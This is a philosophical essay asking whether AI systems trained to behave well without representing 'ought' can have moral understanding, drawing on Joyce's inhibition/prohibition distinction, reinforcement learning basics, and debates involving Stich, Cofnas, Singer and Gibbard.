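# Whether AI systems that behave morally without the concept of "ought" have moral understanding

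## The question and the terms it uses

Ana and Ben each pass a lost wallet on an empty station platform and leave it where it lies. Their behavior would look the same to an observer. Ana leaves the wallet because she has no wish to take it, and she never considers whether she may. Ben could use the money, but he leaves the wallet because he thinks that taking it would be wrong.

The philosopher Richard Joyce marks the difference with a pair of words. In the terms of Joyce (2006), in *The Evolution of Morality*, Ana has an inhibition: an aversion of her own to doing something. Ben has the idea of a prohibition, which is the idea that something is not to be done, whether or not anyone wants to do it. (Joyce's own illustration is a whole imagined community of people like Ana, friendly to one another and without a moral judgement among them.)

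An AI system can resemble Ana. Its developers may have trained it to refrain reliably from harm, while nothing in it represents the thought that harm is forbidden. Whether such a system could still understand morality is at least as much a question about moral concepts and moral knowledge as about machine learning.

### Behaving well, judging and understanding

Whether an agent behaves well, whether it judges morally, and whether it understands morality are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Ana and Ben both behave well, but only Ben makes a moral judgement, meaning a thought or statement that something is right, wrong, owed, deserved or forbidden. A thief who believes that stealing is wrong and pockets the wallet anyway makes the same judgement as Ben but behaves worse than Ana.

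Moral understanding is a grasp of why acts are right or wrong that the agent can use in new cases. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, but on most accounts someone can judge correctly without it. If Ben is six years old and knows only that his mother told him never to take things, he judges correctly about the wallet, but he may have no idea what to say about a coin in a fountain or a coat left out with a note reading "free".

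Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, similarly treats having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and having moral understanding as separate capacities, and holds that a moral agent needs all of them. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. Semler imagines a person who recognises such reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, but does not understand why they matter as they do.

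Some of the confusion comes from the word "moral". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, morality involves judgement about how one ought to behave, and sympathy or altruism without such judgement seems to belong only to "proto-morality". The entry acknowledges that many discussions use a looser notion, on which kindly feeling and helpful conduct are enough. Ana acts morally only in the looser sense. Neither usage is a mistake, and the strict one need not belittle her, since Joyce is willing to praise people who act from love or sympathy, and even to call them virtuous.

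"Moral judgement" also has two uses. Sparks notes in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that writers on machine ethics often apply the phrase to any decision with moral significance, such as a risk score, a medical diagnosis or a manoeuvre by a self-driving car. In that sense, a machine makes good moral judgements if people can trust it with the task, so a braking system that never hits a pedestrian qualifies without any thought about right and wrong. Sparks reserves the phrase for judgements with moral content, and he requires more than the thought that an act is wrong. On his view, an agent that treated every moral question as a calculation of total happiness, and could not wonder whether maximising happiness was right, would not be judging morally at all. This standard is demanding enough that some sincere but rather rigid people might fail it, and the plainer definition given above does not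 include it.

### Disposition, concept and ought

A disposition concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also uses, is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever does. What happens when a thing is struck doesn't always show whether it is fragile. Thick packing may keep a fragile glass whole, and a tough foam dish may fall to pieces when struck because a bystander who hates the sound tears it apart.

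The same caution applies to conduct. A third passer-by who leaves the wallet only because a guard is looking has not shown the disposition that Ana has. Saying that Ana has a prosocial disposition, a settled tendency to help others or avoid harming them, implies that she would also leave the wallet if it held more money and she were less likely to be seen. The tendency can come from any kind of thought or from none, so Ben may have a prosocial disposition as well, though his works through a judgement.

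Concepts are harder to define. They are the building blocks of thoughts: nobody can think that zebras have stripes without some concept of a zebra. Beyond that, philosophers divide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes one camp, the default in cognitive science, that takes concepts to be mental representations, items in the mind that stand for things and combine into thoughts somewhat as words combine into sentences. A rival camp takes a concept to be an ability. To have the concept of a cat, on this view, might be to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. (A further view, that concepts are abstract objects like the meanings of words, matters less to the present question.)

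Semler uses a rough account that leans towards treating concepts as abilities. On this account, having a concept means being able to use it appropriately and accurately. She adds that it may also require flexibility, which a fixed response to one sort of situation would lack. For example, someone who can think "stealing is wrong" and "lying is common" should also be able to think "lying is wrong" and "stealing is common".

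The question concerns norm-representing concepts such as ought, wrong and forbidden, which an agent uses to represent a standard as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that a norm, once a person has adopted it, both guides behaviour and serves as a standard for evaluating it. Ana's aversion guides her behaviour but does not by itself give her a standard for faulting someone who takes the wallet, though she may well dislike seeing it happen.

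"Ought" has several uses, and only one of them is moral. Behme (2006), in a review of *The Evolution of Morality*, sets out the three that Joyce distinguishes:

- The ought of expectation: "the train ought to be here by now."
- The hypothetical ought, which depends on a goal: "if you want quick money, you ought to take the wallet."
- The moral ought: "you ought to leave it alone."

A hypothetical ought no longer applies to a person who drops the goal it depends on. The moral ought, as Joyce describes it, applies to people whatever their goals are, and it has authority, in that ignoring it would be irrational. Joyce calls this combination "practical clout", but he does not make every element of his account a strict condition. Singer (2006), reviewing *The Evolution of Morality*, observes that Joyce allows for some indeterminacy in what counts as moral. Singer also warns that one can set the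 standard for moral judgement so high that nothing a chimpanzee does could ever count as evidence of it. The standard could likewise be set so high that nothing a machine does could count.

### How training gives a system values

Training produces the values of a modern AI system, which nobody writes out line by line. The simplest example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the system does, and training pushes the system to increase this number. The method does not require the system to feel anything, although the word "reward" suggests pleasure.

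The system's policy is the rule it uses to select actions. In the article *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. As the agent gains experience, it adjusts these probabilities to collect more reward over time.

Reward often arrives late, so many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward will follow from a situation or an act. In lecture slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight".

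An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A cleaning robot works in a station. It receives +5 whenever it bins an object from the floor, and −50 whenever a passenger reports a missing belonging, which happens ten steps after the robot has binned it. The robot's training discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so that the quantity to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

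where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, binning a wallet is worth 5 − 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −12.4, against 0 for leaving it (if nothing else of note follows from either act). The immediate reward favours binning, and at first the robot bins wallets. After enough complaints the value function comes to give a negative estimate for that act, and the policy shifts until the probability of leaving a wallet alone is close to 1.

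At that point the robot leaves wallets alone about as reliably as Ana does, though its designers gave it no rule about property. If they then switch off the learning, the reward plays no further part, and only the trained machinery selects what the robot does. A trained system's learned value system is whatever ranks or selects its options in this way, provided that training rather than explicit rules produced it. The word "value" can mislead here, because in reinforcement learning it means predicted reward, and attaching a negative number to an act does not by itself amount to thinking that the act is bad.

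Language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire their values differently. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. People constantly write about what others should have done, so the model picks up the words for obligation and blame, and the patterns in which people use them, before anyone rewards it for good conduct. The next stage is post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks after the training on datasets.

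In one common form of post-training, human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. The language model's policy, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, shifts towards the kind of answers that raters liked. Some developers let an AI system do part of the rating, or give it written principles to rate by.

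Unlike the cleaning robot, which leaves the wallet but cannot talk about it, a language model asked about the wallet will probably answer that taking it is wrong, and give reasons. Its answer may express a moral judgement, or it may only reproduce the form of one.

### The argument

The case against moral understanding in such systems runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems behave morally through dispositions that do not involve the concept of ought.
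2. Having such dispositions does not amount to having that concept.
3. Moral understanding requires the concept.
4. Therefore those systems lack moral understanding.

This is a reconstruction that adds a claim about understanding to Joyce's contrast between wanting and judging, and applies the result to machines, which were not his subject.

The argument has a gap, because a system might have the concept of ought and still behave well from dispositions that do not involve it. Ana, for example, may know that theft is wrong but leave the wallet simply because she does not want it. The conclusion follows only if the first premise is about systems that lack the concept altogether, not just systems that behave well without using it. It is easy to grant that the cleaning robot lacks the concept, but saying the same of a language model is a substantial claim.

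The word "concept" also has to keep one meaning throughout. If having the concept of ought requires a lot, such as language or the ability to question one's own standards, it is easy to accept that a kind disposition does not amount to having it. But it is harder to accept that nobody can understand morality without the concept, since some people who seem to understand morality well might not have it. If having the concept requires less, the first premise becomes harder to accept and the second becomes easier.

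Someone who denies premise 1 might hold that no AI system behaves morally, either because morality in the strict sense needs judgement or because present systems behave well too inconsistently to have a settled disposition. Someone else might accept that the systems behave well but hold that they use the concept of "ought" in doing so, which is more natural to say of language models than of cleaning robots. Saying that a system "thinks" it ought to do something does not settle whether it has the concept. In an example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that people may sensibly say a chess computer thinks it good to get the queen out early, even when they know from its program that it contains no representation with that content. An observer could similarly find it useful to say that the cleaning robot thinks it ought to leave wallets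 alone.

To deny premise 2 is to say that having the concept consists only in having the right dispositions. The view of concepts as abilities suggests this, and so does a view mentioned in Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), on which having a belief is being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. On that view, Ben's belief that theft is wrong would be a set of dispositions. It would have to be a rich set, because even on the ability view, having the concept of a cat includes being able to make inferences about cats as well as recognize them. The robot's habit of passing wallets supports no inferences about theft. Someone who denies premise 2 must therefore still explain which further dispositions would be enough and whether training can produce them.

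One can deny premise 3 and keep the other two. Ana may see that the owner will come back worried, that the wallet may hold his rent, and that leaving it gives him a chance of finding it. She may apply the same reasoning to a lost phone or a borrowed bicycle. If moral understanding consists in grasping such reasons, she could have it without the thought that taking the wallet is wrong, and a machine might too. Defenders of the premise reply that to grasp why an act is wrong, one must at least grasp that it is wrong. This reply succeeds on some theories of understanding and fails on others. Even if it fails, nobody has yet shown that a trained system understands anything about wallets and their owners. Such a system would still have to grasp the reasons that Ana grasps. The cleaning robot does not grasp them, because it has learned only that binning wallets lowers its score.

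## Joyce's community of people who do not want to kill or steal

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce tells a story about lunch before introducing his imagined community. A friend served him a large meal and, as he neared the end, told him not to feel obliged to finish. Joyce replied that he did not feel obliged; he wanted to finish. Wanting to do something is different from judging that one ought to do it, even though either motive would have led him to finish the meal.

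On the same pages (50–51), Joyce extends the point to a whole society. Everyone in it wants to live in peace, people are warm to one another, and violence never happens. Nobody kills or steals, because nobody wants to. The members have inhibitions against these acts, but an observer need not assume that they have the idea of a prohibition.

Suppose a member of the community has a bad fall, wakes up wanting other people's tools, and takes the carpenter's saw. The others can be upset, ask for the saw back, lock their sheds, and tell him how much the carpenter misses it, hoping that his old sympathy returns. But they cannot think that he should not have taken it. If he answers that he likes the saw more than he minds the carpenter's distress, they can only wish he felt differently.

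### The argument and its assumption about love

In the *Précis of The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce says the book's first task is to clarify and provisionally defend the claim that natural selection produced human morality as a distinct adaptation. Biologists already had good explanations of why animals help one another. Walsh, in *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, retells one about vampire bats. A bat that has fed gives blood to a hungry one, and on a later night the roles reverse. The donor loses little, and the blood may save the other bat from starving. Joyce accepts explanations of this kind, and he thinks natural selection made people helpful to their families largely by making them love their families. But he denies that this accounts for morality. He compares offering it as proof of an inborn moral sense to offering our ancestors' ten fingers as proof of an inborn gift for arithmetic.

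The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Making a moral judgement requires, among other things, the capacity to understand prohibitions.
2. Someone can love others, sympathise with them and be averse to harming them without having any idea of a prohibition.
3. So someone can have all of these feelings and aversions and make no moral judgement.
4. If people could have one trait without another, explaining how they got the one does not by itself explain how they got the other.
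5. So an explanation of how humans became nice is not an explanation of how they came to judge morally.

Joyce's argument depends mostly on the assumption, which he calls safe, that love and sympathy do not necessarily contain moral judgements. He agrees that these emotions and judgements usually occur together. A woman who loves her brother, for example, will typically also judge that it would be wrong to hurt him. But Joyce finds it easy to imagine someone who loves another person by any ordinary test and has no wish to hurt him, yet feels no obligation to refrain.

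This seems right for simple affection. A two-year-old who brings her crying brother a blanket is probably not thinking about what she owes him. But it is wrong for other emotions, as Joyce himself says. Walsh reports that, for Joyce, guilt goes with the judgement that one has done something wrong for which one might make amends. So nobody in the community can feel guilty, and its "prosocial emotions" must be of the simpler sort. A critic might add that adult friendship involves thoughts about letting people down, so the members can't be friends in the full sense. That would make the community stranger than it first appears, but the argument would still hold as long as some kindly feelings are free of such thoughts and strong enough to keep the peace.

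Two traits can be separate without needing entirely separate explanations. If love and sympathy reliably caused people to form the idea of a prohibition, then explaining love would take a biologist most of the way to explaining moral judgement. Joyce allows that an account of kindly feeling might be the start of an explanation, but he rules out treating it as the whole explanation.

Joyce does not fault the members' characters. He sides with common sense in holding that actions motivated by kindly emotion can be morally admirable, which Immanuel Kant denied. He even thinks that someone who acts on explicit moral calculation when direct sympathy was available sometimes shows a kind of vice. A man who visits his sick brother only after working out that he must is perhaps an example. Joyce also has no objection to calling love and sympathy "moral sentiments", or the conduct they produce "moral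 virtues", although he notes that philosophers have traditionally required more of a virtue. He insists only that people can have such sentiments and virtues without the capacity for moral judgement.

### What Joyce counts as a moral judgement

Joyce's community argument depends only on the claim that making a moral judgement requires understanding prohibitions. His full account of moral judgement is much more demanding.

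In Joyce's view, a moral judgement expresses both a belief and an attitude. Someone who said that Hitler was evil, and then added that she did not believe it, would seem to take back what she had just said. Listeners would be just as unsure what she meant if she denied having the attitude. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, quotes Joyce's example of a speaker who says that the Elgin Marbles morally ought to go back to Greece, but that she subscribes to no moral standard in favour of returning them.

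The judgement also has the "practical clout" that Joyce ascribes to the moral ought. Walsh illustrates this with Joyce's case of a protester at a fox hunt. If she shouts that she dislikes fox-hunting, she gives the hunters no reason to stop unless they care about her feelings, but if she shouts that it is wrong, she offers them a reason that is supposed to apply however much they enjoy it. Joyce adds that this clout does not come from the threat of punishment or from an institution's rules.

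He supports the point with a comparison to etiquette, which Behme describes in her review of *The Evolution of Morality*. Joyce may eat like a pig when he is alone in front of the television, because his wish to do so outweighs table manners. But if Jack wants to murder John beside an abandoned well on a lonely moor, his wish does not exempt him from the rule against murder. Behme objects that the murder has a victim and the bad manners do not. She is right that the comparison is unfair, and a better one would hold the harm constant. Still, most people would not accept "but I wanted to" as a defence of even a small theft, so the idea of inescapability doesn't depend on this example.

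Joyce holds that moral judgement also involves desert, the idea that people merit reward or punishment for what they do. The carpenter's neighbours may avoid the man who took her saw because he has become unpleasant to live near, but they can't think that he deserves to be avoided.

Joyce's most contested requirement is language. He compares moral words to a slur such as "kraut". Competence with that word requires knowing that it is derogatory, and competence with moral words likewise requires knowing that using them seriously expresses subscription to certain standards. Behme reports another of Joyce's reasons, which is that only a language user can ask whether the standards he applies are justified. She suspects that the requirement is too stringent and cites Ildefonso, a man without language. The writer Temple Grandin holds that people like him have morality, although they lack the concepts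 of just and unjust. Joyce could agree with Grandin in the loose sense of "morality" that covers kindness and good conduct, but he would have to disagree in the strict sense.

Walsh takes two items on this list to be non-negotiable for Joyce: that moral judgements assert something, and that speakers can use them to make demands that hold whatever the hearer wants. The test for a non-negotiable feature comes from the history of chemistry. Chemists once thought that burning things released a stored substance called phlogiston. When they learned that no such substance existed, they didn't conclude that oxygen was phlogiston, because being stored and released was part of what they had meant by the word. Similarly, Joyce would not count a way of talking as moral if speakers could not use it to make demands that went beyond people's own wishes.

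### Chimpanzees

Joyce applies the contrast between inhibition and prohibition to chimpanzees. The primatologist Frans de Waal distinguishes mere regularities in how animals behave from rules that they respect because others enforce them. Chimpanzees appear to have enforced rules. But according to Protevi's *Study questions for Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce wants to credit them only with aversions, inhibitions and desires, and not with thoughts about transgression or deserved punishment.

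In his review of *The Evolution of Morality*, Singer retells a case from de Waal's observations of chimpanzees. Puist helped Luit fend off an attack by Nikkie. When Nikkie later attacked Puist, Puist held out a hand to Luit for support, but Luit did nothing. After the attack, Puist turned on Luit in a fury. De Waal comments that if she was angry because Luit had failed to return her help, chimpanzees may share the human sense of justice. On Joyce's view, she could be furious at not getting the help she wanted without thinking that Luit owed it to her.

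Both readings fit what de Waal saw. The imagined community shows only that Puist's behaviour does not prove she had a thought about justice. To conclude that she had no such thought, Joyce needs his claim that moral concepts require language. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything he says about the community and still think Puist may have had a thought about justice. De Waal has a less demanding view of what a norm is, and in *Natural normativity* (2014) he counts adherence to an ideal or standard as enough.

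### From an aversion to a rule: Westermarck on incest

In 1891 the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that a real moral rule, the taboo on incest, arose from an inhibition. He thought people have evolved to feel sexual aversion towards those they lived with as small children. Since these are almost always siblings, the aversion prevents inbreeding. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that Westermarck and his many followers made the step from aversion to taboo look far too easy. The biologist E. O. Wilson, for instance, wrote of "translating" the aversion into a taboo, as if the two had the same content.

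Suppose a brother and sister, Dan and Eve, grew up in the same house. Dan has an aversion to sex with Eve, and his society has a rule that nobody may have sex with a sibling.

The aversion and the rule apply to different people. If Dan had another sister, raised by relatives in a distant town, the rule would forbid him to sleep with her but he would feel no aversion. He would feel an aversion to an unrelated girl who had shared his nursery, though the rule would let him marry her. Cofnas calls this the representation problem and credits it to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who concluded that an instinct about childhood companions cannot cause a taboo about siblings. A defender of Westermarck might reply that nearly all childhood companions were siblings, so people who put their aversion into words naturally used the word "sister". But then the people who made the rule identified a class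 of relatives and framed a rule about it, which the instinct had not done for them.

A further difficulty is that Dan's aversion concerns what he does, whereas the taboo concerns what everyone does. Cofnas calls this the moralization problem and credits it to the anthropologist Arthur Wolf. Dan's lack of desire for Eve does not give him a view about incest between the brother and sister next door. He might imagine himself in their place and be revolted, so that his aversion extends to what other people do, but he still would not have arrived at a prohibition. Similarly, he may find it revolting that his neighbours eat snails, and leave the room when they do, without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

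Supporters of Westermarck can point to evidence from kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel where unrelated children grew up together in peer groups. In one study, people raised this way felt sexual aversion towards one another and also morally opposed sex between other members of the same peer group. If that is correct, their disapproval depended on who had grown up together rather than who was related, which someone worried about the representation problem would not have expected. Cofnas replies that supporters have misinterpreted the study, and concludes that Westermarck's theory is untenable. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, however, the psychologist Debra Lieberman defends Westermarck's hypothesis about incest taboos as well as incest aversions. Even on the most favourable reading, the study would show only that aversion and disapproval go together in people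 who already live in a society full of moral rules, not that aversion could produce disapproval in people who had never had the idea that anything was forbidden.

Joyce, following David Hume, suggests that this idea arose because people project their emotions onto the world. Dan mistakes his own feeling for a feature of the act. A feature of the act is there for everyone, which would explain why Dan applies the idea to his neighbours as well as to himself. Projection might solve the moralization problem, but it is a further mental operation added to the aversion, and the members of the imagined community evidently have not performed it. It also doesn't explain why the rule is about siblings. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about Joyce's evolutionary hypothesis more generally, but the contrast between inhibition and prohibition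 doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

Cofnas thinks biology influenced morality less directly. On his account, people evolved many likes and dislikes that are not moral in themselves, and those with power enforced rules that served their interests as they saw them. Their dislikes influenced which rules they wanted, but the rules came from people making demands on one another and punishing those who refused. He concludes more generally that selection for avoiding an act does not explain a norm that prohibits it. This is Joyce's point about niceness applied to a single rule, and it gives some reason to think that the gap between inhibition and prohibition is not just a feature of his invented example.

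### Stich's doubts and Fraser's defence

Stich instead questions whether "moral judgement" refers to anything definite. In his 2008 comments, he argues that Joyce has built so much into the notion that there is little reason to think people everywhere make such judgements. Joyce needs them to be universal because he holds that the tendency to make them is innate, and he cites moral precepts in the Egyptian Book of the Dead and the epic of Gilgamesh as evidence. Stich replies that almost nothing is known about the linguistic conventions of the communities that produced those texts, so nobody can say whether their speakers expressed a belief and an attitude together, as Joyce requires. He suspects that judgements of Joyce's kind are a fairly recent Western practice.

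He also objects that Joyce gives too much importance to cooperation. Most societies have rules about what to eat, how to dispose of the dead and how to show deference, and these are as widespread as rules about returning favours.

Fraser (2012), in *The nature of moral judgements and the extent of the moral domain*, defends Joyce on both counts. He criticises the empirical evidence behind the claim that moral judgement is not universal, and outlines several ways of fitting the wide range of norms into an account centred on harm and fairness. Joyce's own book supports the second defence, since Protevi's notes on it list rank and bodily conduct, including cleanliness and sex, among the matters Joyce thinks moral systems everywhere may regulate. This accounts for some of Stich's examples, but it does not explain why Joyce thinks reciprocity came first.

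Stich later went further, arguing in *Did religion play a role in the evolution of morality?* (2019) that there is no well-defined class of moral judgements, and so no faculty for making them. Philosophers had tried for decades to define the class by comparing their intuitions about cases, without success, and there is now some evidence that people from different religious and cultural groups differ on which judgements count as moral.

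Psychologists had another method. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that when people call an act such as hitting another child wrong, they tend to justify the judgement by appeal to harm, justice or rights, hold to it even if someone in authority says the act is fine, and extend it to other places and times. If these features always went together, they might mark out moral judgement as a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has defined it.

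Stich argues that the moral judgements that concern harm are not always the ones that hold regardless of authority, place and time. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, poorer participants condemned some acts regardless of authority, place or time without appealing to harm. In a 2007 study that Stich helped to design, participants' judgements about serious harms, such as slavery in ancient Greece and whipping in the navy, depended on authority and did not carry over to other times and places.

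In 2015, Stich, Daniel Fessler and others carried out a larger study in seven societies, five of them small-scale. Participants heard about seven wrongs, including theft, wife-beating and perjury. In the theft story told to the Shuar of Ecuador, a man called Nantu opens the sack of a foreign traveller who has gone to wash in a stream, and takes about a week's wages. Participants marked on a line how bad each act was. They then marked how bad it would be if a local authority had said it was not bad, if it had happened before their grandparents' grandparents were born, or if it had happened in a place nobody in the village had ever visited. In all seven societies, people rated the acts as less bad when they were long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had the same effect in four societies. In the other three, the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

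These results are a problem for Turiel's four features, but they are weaker evidence against the class of moral judgements itself. Someone who moves her mark a little way along the line may still think that Nantu did wrong. Stich grants that some other set of features might define the class, though he knows of no plausible candidate. He also notes that most concepts are hard to define strictly. If a lack of necessary and sufficient conditions were enough to show that there are no moral judgements, it would rule out many other things too. Fraser's defence predates the seven-society study, so it does not address these newer findings.

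Stich doubts that anyone can separate moral norms from other norms, but he does not doubt that people have norms. In the model he developed with Chandra Sripada, people who acquire a norm store a rule learned from their culture, detect violations of it, and are motivated to follow it and to punish violators. "Don't eat pork" and "don't steal" both work this way. The people in Joyce's community have aversions but no rules, so they have no norms in this sense. Even without the word "moral", Joyce's argument would still show that being averse to theft is different from having a norm against it.

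Stich suggests that norms began as "proto-norms", socially learned packages that include a desire to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances and a desire about how other people behave. If desires can combine into a norm, Joyce's community may be closer to having prohibitions than he allows. Norms might well have come from desires about other people's conduct, but those desires don't amount to a norm until somebody treats the conduct as required. A baker, for example, wants everyone in town to buy her bread, and may be cross with those who don't, without thinking that they are breaking a rule.

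### Must a moral judgement apply to everyone?

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that a moral judgement must be universalizable, meaning that the person who makes it could state it in general terms, without proper names or words like "I" and "my". Joyce rejects this condition. He gives the example of a tribe that considers it permissible to kill foreigners, which it defines as anyone "not descended from the blood of Periboriwa". The definition contains a name, but Joyce thinks we would not hesitate to call the tribe's values moral.

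Singer asks what the elders would say if someone questioned them. They might agree that people of other descent may also kill outsiders, including members of the elders' own tribe. In that case their principle is general, since it allows anyone to kill those who are not of his own blood. Or they might say that the descendants of Periboriwa are protected because they are divine or supremely wise, which is also a general reason. If they felt no need to offer a justification, Singer would begin to doubt that they were making a moral judgement. He adds that Joyce is in an awkward position, because Joyce himself says that moral speakers subscribe to standards, and applying a standard to a particular case seems to involve something general.

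Singer's questions show that the example is less clear than Joyce supposes, but they do not quite refute it. Elders who said only "it is forbidden to kill us" would still have the idea of something not to be done, even by a stranger who badly wanted to do it. That is a prohibition, whether or not it is general enough to satisfy Hare. If Joyce is right, his kindly people would only need prohibitions to make moral judgements, but if Hare is right, they would also need to make those prohibitions general.

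### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that an agent can have good dispositions without the concept of ought, but not that any particular agent with good dispositions lacks the concept. Joyce stipulates that his community lacks it, and stipulation can't settle whether a real agent does.

Joyce must have had the concept when he cleared his plate, because he understood what his friend said. In the comparison with fingers, our ancestors' having ten of them does not show whether they could do arithmetic. So when an AI system refrains from harm and nothing in its conduct requires the thought that harm is forbidden, Joyce's contrast removes one reason for crediting it with that thought. Showing that the thought is absent takes further evidence, just as Joyce needed his claim about language to deny that chimpanzees make moral judgements. That claim would be harder to use against a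 system that regularly produces moral language.

Joyce can describe kindly people without prohibitions and not contradict himself, but this shows only that such people are conceivable. Creatures who live together for long enough, with enough conflicts to settle, might still always end up with prohibitions. Training a system to behave well in enough varied situations might also tend to give it some representation of the standards it is meeting. The thought experiment can't exclude either possibility, because both are claims about causes. Cofnas's work on incest counts against assuming that prohibitions develop automatically, but it concerns one taboo in one species.

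Finally, Joyce's conclusion is about making moral judgements. The members of his community do not understand "ought", since he describes them as lacking the idea. But like Ana with the wallet, they may still grasp the reasons against an act, such as that a killing takes away years that the victim wanted. To conclude that they lack moral understanding, one must also assume that such understanding requires the concept of "ought". Joyce does not argue for this assumption, and he did not need it to explain where moral judgement came from.

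## What it takes to have the concept of ought

To find out whether a child, a chimpanzee or a machine has the idea of a prohibition, we need to know what counts as having it. Philosophers disagree about this almost as much as they do about concepts in general.

### Reasoning with "ought"

Semler's idea that a concept may require flexibility comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who called the requirement the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). An agent that can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, provided the combinations make sense. Suppose Ben thinks that he ought to leave the wallet, and he sees Ana about to pick up someone's umbrella. If he has the concept of "ought", he can also think that Ana ought to leave the umbrella. A parrot that squawks "stealing is wrong" whenever a hand goes into the till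 can't do this, because it can't use parts of the phrase elsewhere.

A concept can also be part of a longer thought. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that someone can accept that if tormenting the cat is bad, then getting one's little brother to do it is bad too, without having decided whether tormenting the cat is bad. Ben can reason this way about taking wallets. But an aversion like Ana's can't be the "if" part of a thought. She could think "if I hated taking wallets, I would hate getting my brother to take them", but that thought is about her own feelings.

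The generality constraint does not show which concept an agent has. Someone could recombine "annoys the stationmaster" just as freely as "wrong". What picks out "ought" would have to be the particular inferences that go with it, and four of these stand out in Ben's case:

- It applies to others. If it would be wrong for Ben to take the wallet, it would be wrong for Ana too, unless her situation differs in some way that matters.
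- It survives a change in what he wants. If Ben's rent falls due and he starts to want the money badly, he can't conclude that taking it has become all right.
- It supports criticism. If Ana takes the wallet, Ben can conclude that she acted wrongly, and not merely that she did something he dislikes.
- He can violate it himself. Ben can think "I took it, I'm glad I did, and I ought not to have."

The last of these is probably the hardest to imitate with wants alone. An agent with only desires can still fail to get what it wants, through clumsiness or weak will. But if Ben wanted the wallet wholeheartedly, took it and feels no regret, then nothing went wrong by the standard of his desires. To think that he made a mistake, he needs a standard separate from them.

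The main difficulty for this account is that competent people reject some of these inferences. A philosophical egoist, who holds that people ought to do only what serves their own interests, thinks that a change in Ben's interests could change what he ought to do. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong, will not criticise Ana. Yet both disagree with Ben, which they could not do without sharing his concept. A defender can reply that having the concept requires being able to follow the inferences, not being willing to draw them. The egoist understands Ben's claim that wanting the money makes no difference, and can say where he thinks Ben goes wrong. This reply seems right, but it leaves vague how many of the inferences an agent must be able to follow, and how well.

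Another worry is that an agent might produce the right inferences without grasping any of them. Semler accepts that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately and appropriately. She does not conclude that they have those concepts, because she thinks having them also requires using them in the sophisticated way humans do. This standard is higher, but it is still about use, so someone who doubted that apt use was enough will probably doubt that sophisticated use is enough.

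### Gibbard on accepting a norm

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from merely internalizing it. Someone has internalized a norm if she tends to act and feel in line with it, in a way that helps her get along with others, whether or not she could put it into words. Gibbard thinks other animals can do this too. Acceptance depends on language. People discuss what to do in situations that are not in front of them and press one another to be consistent. Roughly, a person accepts a norm if she would avow it in a free discussion of this kind and what she would avow tends to influence what she does.

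A person can accept one norm while in the grip of another that conflicts with it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and many continued even though they were visibly upset. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted a norm against hurting others but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. Afterwards they could have said that they ought to have stopped. Someone can also be too embarrassed to walk out of a laboratory without ever having thought that people ought to be polite to experimenters.

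Gibbard also holds that an act is morally wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes an objection from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. If Gibbard is right, anyone who judges an act wrong must be able to judge whether guilt is appropriate. But children do not understand guilt until they are about seven, and Nichols thinks they make moral judgements by the age of four.

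This objection, if it succeeds, counts against tying wrongness to guilt, but not against the distinction between accepting a norm and internalizing one. A four-year-old who insists that nobody may push, and who objects when her friend pushes, is already avowing a norm and demanding consistency. People without language are a harder case for the distinction. Ildefonso, whom Behme cites against Joyce, had no language and so could not avow anything in a discussion. Gibbard's account therefore seems to imply that he accepted no norms. A defender could say that discussion is only how acceptance usually arises, but would then have to say what acceptance is in someone who has never discussed anything.

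### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

Nichols's claim about four-year-olds rests on the test behind Turiel's four features of moral judgement. When Turiel began this work in the 1970s, his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg held that children under about six see a wrong act as little more than one that gets punished. Turiel suspected that children distinguished between kinds of rule much earlier.

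The researcher tells the child a short story in which, for example, one child pushes another off a swing, and asks whether this was wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. Then the researcher asks the same questions about a child who wears pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children tell the two apart by their fourth birthday. They think pushing is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts, but wearing pyjamas is fine if the teacher allows it.

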